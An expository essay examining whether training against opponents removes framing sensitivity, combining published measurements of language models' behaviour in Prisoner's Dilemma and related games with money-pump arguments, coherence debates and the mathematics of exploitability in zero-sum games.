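# Does competitive training remove framing sensitivity? The exploitation argument and its limits

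## Framing, games and training against opponents

A decision-maker is framing-sensitive if it chooses differently when only the presentation of a choice changes, such as the wording, the labels on the options, their order, or the story around them. Psychologists have long known that people have this trait, and researchers have more recently found it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to one argument, which draws on game theory and machine learning, the trait should disappear from any agent that trains against opponents. Opponents who control the wording can push a framing-sensitive agent into losing choices, and training then removes whatever made it lose. Whether this argument is right depends partly on what counts as a mere change of presentation and partly on what the training rewards.

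### One game, two stories

The best-known human example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the question described the certain result as 200 people saved, 72% of 152 respondents chose it. When it described the same result as 400 people dead, 22% of another 155 did. Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" for the decision-maker's own conception of the problem, which depends on the person as well as the wording. Here "frame" means only the presentation, since that is the part somebody else can change.

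The disease problem has a single decision-maker. In a game, each player's result also depends on what the others do, and "the same problem in other words" needs a more careful statement. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give one. Take a game for two players. Each player i has a set of actions, and a payoff function uᵢ that assigns a number to every pair of actions. A second presentation f of this game is payoff-equivalent to the first if there are one-to-one renamings of the actions, ℓ₁ for player 1 and ℓ₂ for player 2, such that for both players and for every pair of actions a₁ and a₂:

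uᵢᶠ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂)

After we rename both players' actions, the payoffs in the second presentation match those in the first, so any remaining difference is payoff-irrelevant. An agent is frame-invariant if it chooses the same way in all such presentations, up to the renaming. For example, if it picks an action 30% of the time in one presentation, it picks that action's counterpart 30% of the time in every other.

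The example payoffs below come from an experiment by Lorè and Heydari (2024) in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*. They are in points, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose C** | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| **You choose D** | 10, 2 | 3, 3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a player who chooses C ("cooperate"), D ("defect") earns 10 points and C earns 5. Against a player who chooses D, D earns 3 and C earns 2. So D earns more whatever the other player does, yet two players who both defect get 3 points each, while two who both cooperate get 5. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

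Lorè and Heydari's *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) presents this table through several stories, printed in full in the preprint. In the business version, the chief executives of two firms on neutral terms each privately choose strategy C or D, and the points measure profit. In the friendly version, two friends each privately choose code of conduct C or D, and the points are a subjective score for how well the outcome suits the friendship and the chooser's own values. The sentences that state the payoffs are identical. The two versions are payoff-equivalent by the definition above, and the renaming is trivial because both use the labels C and D.

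However, the friendly story also changes what the points stand for. On a strict reading this makes no difference, because the score already includes the value of the friendship, and 10 is still more than 5. But a reader could easily count the friendship twice, once in the points and again on top of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 did roughly that when Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain a cooperative choice. It wrote that the friendship would matter beyond the interaction even if it ended up with fewer points. Whether this is a mistake about the game or a sensible guess at what the prompt's author cares about is partly a matter of taste. Swapping labels or reordering the options doesn't create this ambiguity, so those changes are better tests of framing sensitivity alone.

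### Policies, rewards and kinds of game

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a choice, or into probabilities over choices. A language model observes the wording of its prompt, so its policy can depend on that wording. Reward is the number that a training procedure assigns to the result of a choice, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make choices with higher reward more likely. Because the adjustment depends only on reward, training does not select against a habit that does not lower reward in the games the agent happens to play, however irrational the habit looks.

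Competitive training is reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on how well the agent does against others with opposed interests. In self-play, the opponent is a current or earlier copy of the agent, so it usually gets stronger as the agent does. A fixed opponent keeps the same policy throughout training.

How far players' interests are opposed depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one takes both coins if the faces match while the other takes both if they differ. In a common-interest game, the players' payoffs rise and fall together, as when two people who have lost each other in a town want only to end up in the same place. A mixed-motive game lies between the two. The table above shows one, in which the players' points add up to 10 if both cooperate, 12 if one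 defects on a cooperator and 6 if both defect, so each can gain at the other's expense and both can lose together.

### How far wording moves language models

Several groups have measured framing effects in language models as released, with no added competitive training. Lorè and Heydari ran the largest of the early experiments. They tested three models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, LLaMa-2 from Meta) on four games and five stories, and collected 300 single-letter answers for every combination. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma they used Chicken, in which defecting pays against a cooperator but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both; the Stag Hunt, in which cooperating pays best if the other player also cooperates and badly otherwise; and the Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. All three models cooperated most in the story about two friends.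 GPT-3.5's answers depended more on the story than on the game.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues used these results to measure frame-invariance, keeping only the business and friendly stories. They did no new runs. They didn't have the individual answers, so they read the cooperation rates off the published charts and rounded them to counts out of 300. The rates below are therefore approximate, with the business story first.

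| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Delight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% → 32% | 13% → 34% | 17% → 34% | 19% → 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% → 99% | 0% → 99% | 82% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% → 91% | 14% → 93% | 57% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

GPT-4 went from never cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma to almost always cooperating, a change too large to be explained by any plausible error in reading a bar chart. Over all twelve pairs, the friendly story raised cooperation by an average of 44 percentage points. As a stress test, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues multiplied every shift by 0.7, which lowers the average to 31 points. They chose that factor themselves, and it is not an estimate of the error in the chart readings.

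GPT-3.5 was the most frame-invariant of the three models in this comparison. It scored 0.967, where 1 means identical behaviour under both stories, while GPT-4 scored 0.651. But GPT-3.5 mostly defected whatever the story or game, even in the Prisoner's Delight, where defecting is worse. An agent can therefore be frame-invariant because it ignores the payoffs. People who hope that training will remove framing sensitivity presumably want an agent that is frame-invariant because it works them out.

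All three models are now several generations old. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built on one of six simple two-player games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each model played against itself, with the games presented in three ways: the story alone, the story with numerical payoffs, and the payoffs alone.

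Adding payoff numbers to the story made the models more self-interested. Across the 14 models that played both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of equilibrium choices rose by 7.7 percentage points and the share of choices that maximised the players' total payoff fell by 10.6. The share of total-maximising choices fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two others, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. Removing the story had a larger effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the 15 models cooperated in 47% of cases when given only the story, but defected, which is the equilibrium choice, about 91% of the time when given only the payoffs.

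It is unclear how much of this is framing in the strict sense. A story can rank the outcomes without showing how much better one is than another, and the numbers add that information. It makes no difference to a player who wants points in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the ranking alone makes defection the better choice, but in Chicken it determines how much risk of mutual disaster is worth taking. The stories may also leave some doubt about which game is being played: two people who classified 30 of them without seeing the payoffs agreed on 26. And a model given numbers may treat the players' scores as all that counts and ignore the civilians under the drones. The drop in cooperation could come from any of these, and the experiment does not separate them.

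Another test by Cobben and colleagues avoids the problem. In 180 pure coordination scenarios, two copies of a model had to pick the same option without communicating. With payoffs shown, they succeeded 85% of the time, against 50% for random choice. Shuffling the order of the options, which is irrelevant to payoffs by any standard, lowered success by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for the stronger models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

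Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested framing in its purest form by renaming the actions in a game. Four older open models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families played 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. With the actions named Cooperate and Defect, the three larger models cooperated in every round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt step by step. Removing a sentence that gave away the equilibrium, dropping the name of the game and rescaling the payoffs left cooperation in these models at 89% or more. Replacing the two action names with Circle and Square lowered it to between 36% and 52%. Each condition had only a handful of runs, and results varied widely between them, but so large a drop is hard to attribute to noise. The word "cooperate" apparently triggered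 the cooperation, a habit that ordinary training on text could produce without anyone intending it.

The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, looked like the competent one at first because it recognised a famous puzzle. Under the game's usual name, it defected 98% of the time, as theory recommends. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos presented the same payoffs and action words as a neutral task, it cooperated in about half of the rounds on average, and in all of them when they removed the randomness from its answers.

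Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, object that printing a payoff table in the prompt signals to the model that it is in a game. They had a language model write many stories around one Prisoner's Dilemma, with no payoffs stated, and presented each story twice with the labels A and B swapped to cancel out any preference for one letter. GPT-4o cooperated 72% of the time when the other party was an ally and 44% when it was an enemy. For Llama 3.3 the figures were 54% and 40%. Some settings had a much larger effect. Among allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 98% to 37% when the story was set in an invented world instead of the real one. Because the payoffs are unstated, the stories may not all convey the same ones, so part of the variation may be a reasonable response to different games.

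Smaller results point the same way. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described one bluffing game in three ways and found large effects that differed between two models. It ran only ten games per condition, though, and corrected an earlier version of its results. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying the payoffs of a repeated game by a constant changed how often five models cooperated. Strictly, this falls outside the definition above, which requires the payoffs to match exactly, but game theory treats the rescaled game as the same one because changing the units doesn't change anyone's incentives.

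*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) complicates giving a model a single score for framing sensitivity. It describes games in which players draw on or contribute to a common pool, with a suggested amount already filled in. The same model could put most of its probability on the suggested amount under one wording and almost none under a trivial rephrasing of the same sentence, so susceptibility depended on the combination of model and prompt. A model that holds steady under the two or three wordings a researcher tries may still change its behavior under another. Such tests therefore give only a lower bound on its sensitivity, and the underestimate matters most when an opponent can search for a wording that works.

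## The argument that exploitation trains framing sensitivity away

A framing-sensitive agent can lose money to anyone who chooses how its options are described. Suppose an agent has 100 coins and a certificate, X, that will pay out 20 more. A trader has a lottery ticket, Y, that will pay 50 coins with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, which also averages 20. The trader can truthfully describe the same payouts as gains or as losses. In terms of gains, X keeps 20 of a possible 50 coins, and Y has a 40% chance of keeping all 50. In terms of losses, X gives up 30 of the 50 for certain, and Y has a 60% chance of giving up all 50. Like most respondents to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the agent prefers the certain option when it hears about gains and the gamble when it hears about losses. Under either description, it will pay 1 coin to swap for the option it prefers.

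| Swap | Trader describes | Agent hands over | Agent gets | Agent's coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | losses | X and 1 coin | Y | 99 |
| 2 | gains | Y and 1 coin | X | 98 |
| 3 | losses | X and 1 coin | Y | 97 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 10 | gains | Y and 1 coin | X | 90 |

After ten swaps the agent holds X again but is 10 coins poorer, though it wanted to make each trade when the trader offered it. Such a series of trades is called a money pump. This one doesn't work on a frame-invariant agent. If that agent prefers X by more than a coin, it will pay to swap Y for X, but it will never pay to swap back, however the trader describes the two.

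A trader can exploit the agent even if its preference between X and Y never reverses. Suppose the agent values X at 3 coins more than Y under the gain description but only 1 coin more under the loss description. The trader uses the loss description and offers Y plus 1.10 coins for X, and the agent accepts. The trader then switches to the gain description and sells X back for Y plus 2.90 coins. The agent has X again but is 1.80 coins poorer. A trader can take at most the gap between the two valuations per round trip, here 3 − 1 = 2 coins.

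### The classic pump and the framing pump

In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes described the classic money pump, crediting the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A department head offers a Mr S. a job as a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500, or an assistant professor at $6,000. Mr S. prefers full to associate professor because the prestige outweighs the small difference in salary, and associate to assistant professor for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige. For $25, the head arranges for him to be an associate professor instead of an assistant professor. For another $25, the head makes him a full professor. The head then offers him the assistant professorship, which he prefers to the full one. If Mr S. pays a third time, he is $75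 poorer and has the job he could have had for nothing.

Mr S. has cyclic preferences, which require at least three options, whereas the framing pump needs only two options and two descriptions. The department head exploits Mr S. just by making offers in the right order, while the trader in the first example has to control the wording. Mr S. could discover his problem by writing down his three preferences. A framing-sensitive agent's preferences look orderly under either description, so to find the fault it has to notice that both descriptions refer to the same thing.

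In a game whose payoffs are fixed in advance, we can't defend a framing-sensitive agent by saying that "X described as a gain" and "X described as a loss" are different options and it is entitled to feel differently about them. The certificate pays 20 coins under either description, and the score counts only coins. Davidson and colleagues make a similar argument about people whose preferences change over time. They suggest that we can treat the same thing at two different times as two alternatives, which removes the apparent inconsistency. In general, it is hard to say when treating one thing as two options is legitimate.

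Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, takes it as obvious, without proof, that somebody who prefers A to B or B to A depending on the phrasing is certainly open to a money pump. From then on, he assumes that preferences change only when the objective conditions do, and his theorems cover only such preferences. One of them shows that, under two further technical assumptions, an agent is immune to a "strong" money pump, one that returns both parties to exactly where they began, if and only if its preferences are transitive (whoever likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C). The framing pump is strong, and Armstrong points out that a trader can repeat a strong pump until the victim runs out of cash or changes its preferences.

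A contributor to the discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* lists several assumptions behind the pump, including that the agent would still accept the trade if it came out slightly worse, and that its past trades don't influence what it wants now. The second assumption would fail if Mr S. became suspicious after the second $25. A language model that receives each offer in a fresh conversation has no record of the earlier ones, so this assumption is more realistic for it than for a professor.

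### From losing money to losing the trait

Udell (2022) connected this argument to training in *Agency and Coherence*, a short LessWrong post whose reasoning he labelled "spitballing". He begins with a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, about an agent that trades five apples on Monday for something it trades for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades two oranges for four apples, losing an apple each time round. Yudkowsky's idea is that training that removes such losses one at a time makes the agent's separate habits consistent with each other. The agent then comes to resemble one that maximises a single measure of value, although no part of it checks for overall consistency.

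Udell imagines a population of replicators, each with a random set of reflexes that turn one situation into another. Some go round in circles, turning A into B, B into C and C back into A. Others reach a useful situation by a wasteful route. Those whose reflexes never undo each other get to useful situations more often and leave more copies. The pressure towards consistency is fairly mild, since an environment of dead matter produces traps at random, and an inconsistent replicator loses only when it happens to meet one. Once consistent agents are common, they look for the inconsistent ones and exploit them. Udell concludes that most machine-learning models, which train alone on a stream of data, face weaker pressure than they would among scheming opponents, but that this weaker pressure would also add up over enough training.

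Suppose, as an illustration, that one wording in a hundred makes an agent lose 1 coin and the rest do no harm. If wordings come up at random, the agent loses 100 coins on average over 10,000 rounds. An opponent who has found the bad wording can use it every round, and the agent then loses 10,000 coins. The agent has the same flaw in both cases, but it meets the harmful wording 100 times as often in the second.

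Udell doesn't mention wording, but his argument extends naturally to it, since framing sensitivity is a kind of inconsistency. He also reports no experiment and gives no formal model. His replicators leave more or fewer copies of themselves, while machine learning usually adjusts the numerical parameters of a single model. It's not obvious that the two processes would remove the same flaws.

A commenter under Udell's post argued that a consistent agent can lose to a faster, careless one. In the commenter's example, one agent is always consistent and takes 1 unit of time per step, while the other makes a mistake on 1% of steps but takes 0.99 units. According to the commenter, the careless agent wins on average on tasks of up to 68 steps. The commenter gives no derivation, but 68 is the largest number of steps for which the careless agent is still more likely than not to make no mistakes (0.99⁶⁸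 ≈ 0.505, 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.4998). Frame-invariance could be a disadvantage in the same way, because an agent that rewrites each problem in neutral terms before answering uses extra computation on every problem, including the many where the wording would have done no harm. The commenter grants that the calculation no longer applies once a consistent agent exists to exploit the others, but such an agent first has to develop in an environment where carelessness saves time.

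### A force of unknown strength

The wider debate is about coherence arguments, which hold that an agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility will lose things it values in some series of choices. Maximising expected utility means giving each outcome a value, weighting each value by the outcome's probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. Some people have inferred that a highly intelligent AI will pursue goals consistently, and so might be dangerous if its goals differ from ours. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that coherence arguments can't support this conclusion because any behaviour maximises some utility function. His example is a robot that only twitches, which we wouldn't call goal-directed even though it maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else.

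The objection also applies to money pumps. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped him, but he wanted to see Paris. Likewise, the agent that made ten swaps might have wanted to make exactly those swaps.

Grace, who works on forecasting the effects of AI, gives two replies. The first is that Shah's argument is about logical implication, but what matters is probability, and coherence arguments can make some behaviour much more likely without ruling anything out. The second is that an agent can look consistent from outside without being so. Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in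 the evenings. The assistant might conceivably have wanted that exact sequence. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is now paying $6 for something no better than what it had for $5, so by its own lights it has a reason to change.

Grace identifies three ways such reasons could have effects: the agent may reform itself, the designers or the selection process that produced it may favour consistent agents, or consistent agents may beat inconsistent ones in competition. The exploitation argument depends on the second and third. Grace mainly discusses the first, and says she expects the other two to be similar but hasn't thought them through.

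Shah replied in the comments on Grace's post that she had mistaken his target. He thinks the argument works if we assume from the start that an agent cares about reasonably simple things. He had claimed that intelligence alone doesn't show that an agent cares about anything. Grace then distinguished agents that weakly have goals, which are sometimes drawn towards some outcomes, from agents that strongly have goals and pursue them consistently. On her account, there is a force pushing agents from weakly to strongly having goals, though perhaps none on an agent with no goals at all. Shah said this was basically right, and that he didn't know how strong the force was either.

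Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought the dispute had missed the main difficulty. Grace's reply relies on preferences inside the agent that are distinct from its behaviour, and Ngo complained in the same comments that neither she nor anyone else has explained what those preferences are in a real system. He compared utility to a video game character's health points. One could prove theorems about health points, and they have something to do with health, but a doctor would be wrong to design an artificial liver to maximise them.

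I think Ngo's objection is the better one in general, but it matters much less for competitive training, where the designer defines the reward. If training scores the agent in the first example on coins, the agent loses 10 coins over ten swaps that return it to X, whatever it really wants. Shah's point also matters much less here, because a twitching robot scores badly in any game where twitching loses.

 

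On the strength of this force, Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. Many people still give answers to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries, that can't both maximise expected utility. She adds that machines have sometimes done quickly what took evolution a very long time, and that other forces may have favoured some inconsistency in humans, for example because hypocrisy can benefit social animals. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* goes further, arguing that strong coherence is absent from humans and every other animal, and seems unlikely to emerge from deep learning. Neither observation is strong evidence about competitive training, because few humans have spent their lives playing against someone who profits from their every inconsistency.

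*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021; primary author Grace) lists four conditions for exploitation to make an agent more coherent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for it to bother. The loss must motivate it to become coherent, rather than lead it to infer that losing money is good because each of the trades was good. And it must be able to change its own preferences. In training, an outside procedure makes the changes, and it can respond to a loss without anybody detecting the cause. The size of the loss and the kind of change that follows still matter just as much.

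### The four premises

Put together, these sources give an argument with four premises.

1. Cost: a framing-sensitive agent loses payoff to whoever controls the frame.
2. Opportunity: the opponents that the agent meets in training control frames, and they find the harmful ones.
3. Transmission: the loss reaches the trait, so that training changes whatever made the agent respond to the wording.
4. Direction: the change is towards frame-invariance, and not towards some other repair that stops the loss.

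If all four premises are true, competitive training should make framing sensitivity rarer. The money pump supports Cost, but only by showing that the agent loses in some situations. Some inconsistencies give an opponent nothing to exploit. Udell's contrast between random and deliberate traps bears on Opportunity, which depends heavily on the rules of the game. For example, a trader who writes his own offers can choose how to frame them, but an opponent in matching pennies can only show heads or tails.

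Transmission is a claim about the training procedure. An agent may lose 10 coins to a money pump, make 50 coins elsewhere in a long game, and receive a single score at the end. The procedure has to connect the lower score to the agent's responses to wording, and how well it does so depends on how it computes policy updates from rewards.

The agent in the first example could stop losing coins in at least three ways. It could learn that X and Y are worth the same under both descriptions, and so stop paying to swap them. It could refuse every trade, which would make it frame-invariant but useless for trading. Or it could refuse trades only when it hears about losses, which would leave it holding X and stop the pump. That last agent would still pick X after one description and Y after the other if asked to choose outright. All three earn the same reward against this trader, so training against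 him alone does not favor the first.

Several common kinds of training lack one of the premises. With a fixed opponent, Opportunity is only half true, since the opponent may use a harmful frame but will not search for new ones. Training can then remove the weakness this opponent exploits and leave the others. Cooperative partners undermine Cost, because a partner who earns more when the agent earns more has no reason to choose a harmful frame. Responding to labels can even help, as when two players who can't communicate both pick the option that stands out. When nobody chose the frames, the other half of Opportunity is missing, and harmful wordings come up only by chance, as in Udell's environment of random traps.

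## When a framing-sensitive agent loses and when it does not

The money pump supports the Cost premise for agents that trade, but an agent can always refuse to trade. In most zero-sum games the agent must choose something every round, and we can calculate exactly how much it loses by being sensitive to wording. That loss depends on both what the opponent knows and what he controls.

### Matching pennies under two frames

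An agent plays matching pennies for 1 coin a round, winning if the two faces differ and losing if they match. Each round comes with one of two cover stories, frame A or frame B, but the rules are the same. Under A the agent shows heads with probability 0.8, and under B with probability 0.4. The opponent knows both probabilities, perhaps from watching earlier rounds, but must show his coin without seeing the agent's.

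Suppose the agent shows heads with probability p. If the opponent shows heads, the agent wins 1 coin with probability 1 − p and loses 1 with probability p, for an average gain of 1 − 2p. If the opponent shows tails, the average gain is 2p − 1. The opponent does best by showing the face the agent favours, and the agent then loses an average of |2p − 1| coins per round, which is 0.6 under frame A and 0.2 under frame B.

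| Opponent's position | His play | Agent's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| He picks the frame | Always picks A and shows heads | 0.6 |
| A and B are equally likely, and he sees which one it is | Heads under A, tails under B | (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4 |
| A and B are equally likely, and he does not see which one it is | Always heads, because the agent shows heads 60% of the time overall | 0.2 |
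| He shows heads and tails at random, 50/50 | The same under both frames | 0 |

So an opponent can exploit framing sensitivity without any control over the wording. An opponent who sees the frame raises the agent's loss from 0.2 to 0.4, and one who chooses the frame raises it to 0.6. The first 0.2 does not come from framing, because an agent that showed heads 60% of the time under both frames would lose that much to any opponent who knew its habits.

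The same ordering holds for any set of frames. An opponent wins at least as much by choosing the frame as by only seeing it, and at least as much by seeing it as by not seeing it. Let d = 2p − 1 be the agent's lean towards heads, which is +0.6 under A and −0.2 under B. An opponent who chooses the frame wins the largest |d|. One who only sees the frame wins the average of |d|, which can't exceed the largest. One who doesn't see it wins the absolute value of the average d, which can't exceed the average of |d| because leans in opposite directions cancel.

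Seeing the frame does not always help the opponent. If the agent showed heads with probability 0.8 under A and 0.6 under B, the opponent would show heads in both cases. An unreliable hint about the frame can also be useless. In the original example, suppose the opponent guesses the frame correctly 70% of the time. When he guesses B, the agent shows heads with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52, so the opponent should still show heads, as he would with no hint. His guesses help him only when more than 75% of them are right.

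In the last row, the opponent can't be exploited because he plays 50/50, but he also gains nothing from the agent's mistakes, so there are no losses for training to correct. To profit, he has to favor one side too, which is risky. If he always shows heads and the agent notices, the agent can always show tails and win 1 coin a round.

### When a policy is unexploitable

These numbers are a case of a general result. In any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions, let g(x) be the average payoff that strategy x guarantees the agent, meaning what it earns against an opponent who knows x and replies in the most damaging way. A minimax strategy maximizes g(x). By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, this maximum equals the lowest average payoff to which the opponent can hold the agent, and it is called the value of the game, v.

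The exploitability of a strategy x is v − g(x), the amount by which its payoff against a best-responding opponent falls short of the game's value v. It is never negative and is zero only for minimax strategies. In matching pennies, v = 0 and g(x) = −|2p − 1|, where p is the probability of playing heads.

A policy π gives a strategy π(f) for every frame f, with the actions translated back to their original names. If the opponent can see the frame, the policy is unexploitable exactly when π(f) is a minimax strategy for every frame that can come up.

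- If the opponent picks the frame, he picks the one that hurts most, so the policy's exploitability is the largest of the numbers v − g(π(f)).
- If each frame comes up by chance with some probability w(f) > 0, the opponent can give each frame its own best reply. The exploitability is then the sum of w(f) × [v − g(π(f))] over all frames.

Every number v − g(π(f)) is at least zero, so the largest of them and their weighted sum are each zero exactly when all of them are zero, that is, when every π(f) is a minimax strategy.

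The second case requires an opponent who can reply to each frame separately. An opponent who can't see the frame has to choose one reply to the whole mixture, so only the average of the agent's strategies has to be minimax.

The only minimax strategy in matching pennies is to show each face half the time. An agent that nobody can exploit must therefore play 50/50 under every visible frame, which makes it frame-invariant. The same is true of rock-paper-scissors, where the only minimax strategy is to play each option a third of the time.

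But the loss depends on how far the agent's play is from minimax, not on how much it varies between frames. An agent that always shows heads is frame-invariant and can lose 1 coin every round, whereas one that shows heads 52% of the time under A and 48% under B is framing-sensitive and loses at most 0.04 coins per round on average. When losses do push an agent towards invariance in such games, it is only because there is a single safe way to play.

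### Inconsistency that costs nothing

If the agent in matching pennies may also pass, in which case no coins change hands, the value of the game is still 0. Against an opponent who shows heads, the agent earns on average its probability of showing tails minus its probability of showing heads, and against one who shows tails it earns the reverse. Any strategy that shows heads and tails equally often is therefore minimax, however often it passes. So if an agent always passes under frame A and plays 50/50 under frame B, no opponent can profit from the difference, even one who writes the cover stories.

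Many ordinary games have several minimax strategies. In tic-tac-toe, which the British call noughts and crosses, perfect play leads to a draw wherever the first player starts. An agent could open in the corner when the game is called tic-tac-toe and in the centre when it is called noughts and crosses, then play perfectly. It would never lose, so its inconsistency would not worsen its results against a perfect opponent.

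Against a weaker opponent, the inconsistency may lead to fewer wins. After a corner opening, the second player can avoid defeat only by replying in the centre, one of eight possible replies. After a centre opening, four of the eight replies avoid defeat. An opponent whose first reply is random therefore reaches a losing position seven times in eight after a corner opening, but only half the time after a centre opening. Minimax strategies all guarantee the same result, but one may win more often than another when the opponent makes mistakes.

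Framing sensitivity can help an agent if the opponent doesn't see the frame. Suppose the agent shows heads with probability 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B, and each round the two frames are equally likely. Overall it shows heads half the time, so the opponent can do no better than break even on average. The frame gives the agent a private source of randomness, which matters most if the agent can't randomise by itself, such as a language model that always gives its most probable answer. If such an agent ignores the frame, it shows the same face every time and loses 1 coin a round to an opponent who notices. If it shows heads under A and tails under B, the opponent can again only break even on average.

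The agent avoids losses only if the opponent cannot tell which frame is in force, so the frame must stay private and change often. Suppose the agent plays heads with probability 0.7 in frame A and 0.3 in frame B. If the opponent guesses the frame correctly a fraction r of the time, the agent loses an average of 0.4 × (2r − 1) per round, or 0.2 when the opponent is right three times in four. The opponent can also learn the frame from the agent's play if it rarely changes. If the two frames were equally likely at the start, then after seven heads in ten rounds frame A is about 30 times as likely as frame B, since (0.7/0.3)⁴ ≈ 29.6.

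Frames can be harmless even when everyone sees them, if the players' interests are only partly opposed. Two drivers who meet at a crossroads are playing something like Chicken, and a traffic light shows them who goes first. The light doesn't change anyone's payoffs, but each driver does well to obey it as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which an outside signal suggests an action to each player and no player gains by ignoring the suggestion while the others follow theirs. *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) equates correlated equilibrium with the absence of arbitrage, the chance for an outsider to make a riskless profit, when money is available as a medium of exchange. On that account, players can base their actions on a signal that doesn't affect their payoffs without giving an outsider anything to exploit.

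### Agents that see the pump coming

Decision theorists have also objected to the money pump itself. One objection is that a sensible agent would foresee it. Suppose that Mr S. knows in advance all three $25 offers that take him from assistant to associate to full professor and back, and that any refusal ends the bargaining.

He can then use backward induction, which means working out what he would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there. At the last offer, he would trade the full professorship for the assistant's job. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him an assistant again and $75 poorer, and he would rather stay an associate. So he accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and becomes an associate professor for $25, which he prefers to his original job. Gustafsson (2022) concedes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that foresight defeats the standard pump in this way.

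Foresight also stops the ten-swap framing pump. An agent that holds X and hears the loss description wants Y. But it refuses the swap because it knows that it would pay to swap back once the trader changed to the gain description, which would leave it with X and 2 fewer coins.

Gustafsson's reply is the Upfront Money Pump, in which the exploiter starts by offering the victim a way out for a fee. A version based on wording needs only two offers. The agent holds X and 100 coins, and the trader starts with the gain description, under which the agent values X over Y by more than 1 coin. He offers to leave for 1 coin. If the agent refuses, he will switch to the loss description and offer Y in exchange for X and 1 coin. The agent foresees that it would accept, so it is choosing between X with 99 coins and Y with 99 coins. It prefers X and pays him to leave, though it would have kept X and all 100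 coins by refusing both offers.

In Gustafsson's own version, the agent's preferences are circular but fixed, and the pump takes three offers. An earlier pump, from Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*, relied on a persistent exploiter. Its weakness was the assumption that the agent would keep trusting its own rationality after making a move it regarded as irrational. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this assumption with a pump in which the choice that backward induction recommends always ends the dealing. The two-offer version above has the same property.

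In all these pumps, the agent knows every offer in advance. Gustafsson insists on this because losing to somebody who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. The Cost premise, however, concerns only whether the agent loses. An opponent has no reason to announce his offers. An agent that doesn't know what is coming can't use backward induction, so the simple ten-swap pump still works against it.

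### Agents that stick to a plan

An agent could also plan at the start to keep X and then refuse every offer, however attractive it sounds. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes a similar strategy, in which the agent considers all the possible sequences of choices before it starts.

In *On Money Pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to money pumps and show that behaviour can be invulnerable even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions. Such behaviour can also meet a further requirement that they call maximal opportunism. They need two more conditions besides maximal opportunism to derive the kind of consistent ranking that money-pump arguments are supposed to establish.

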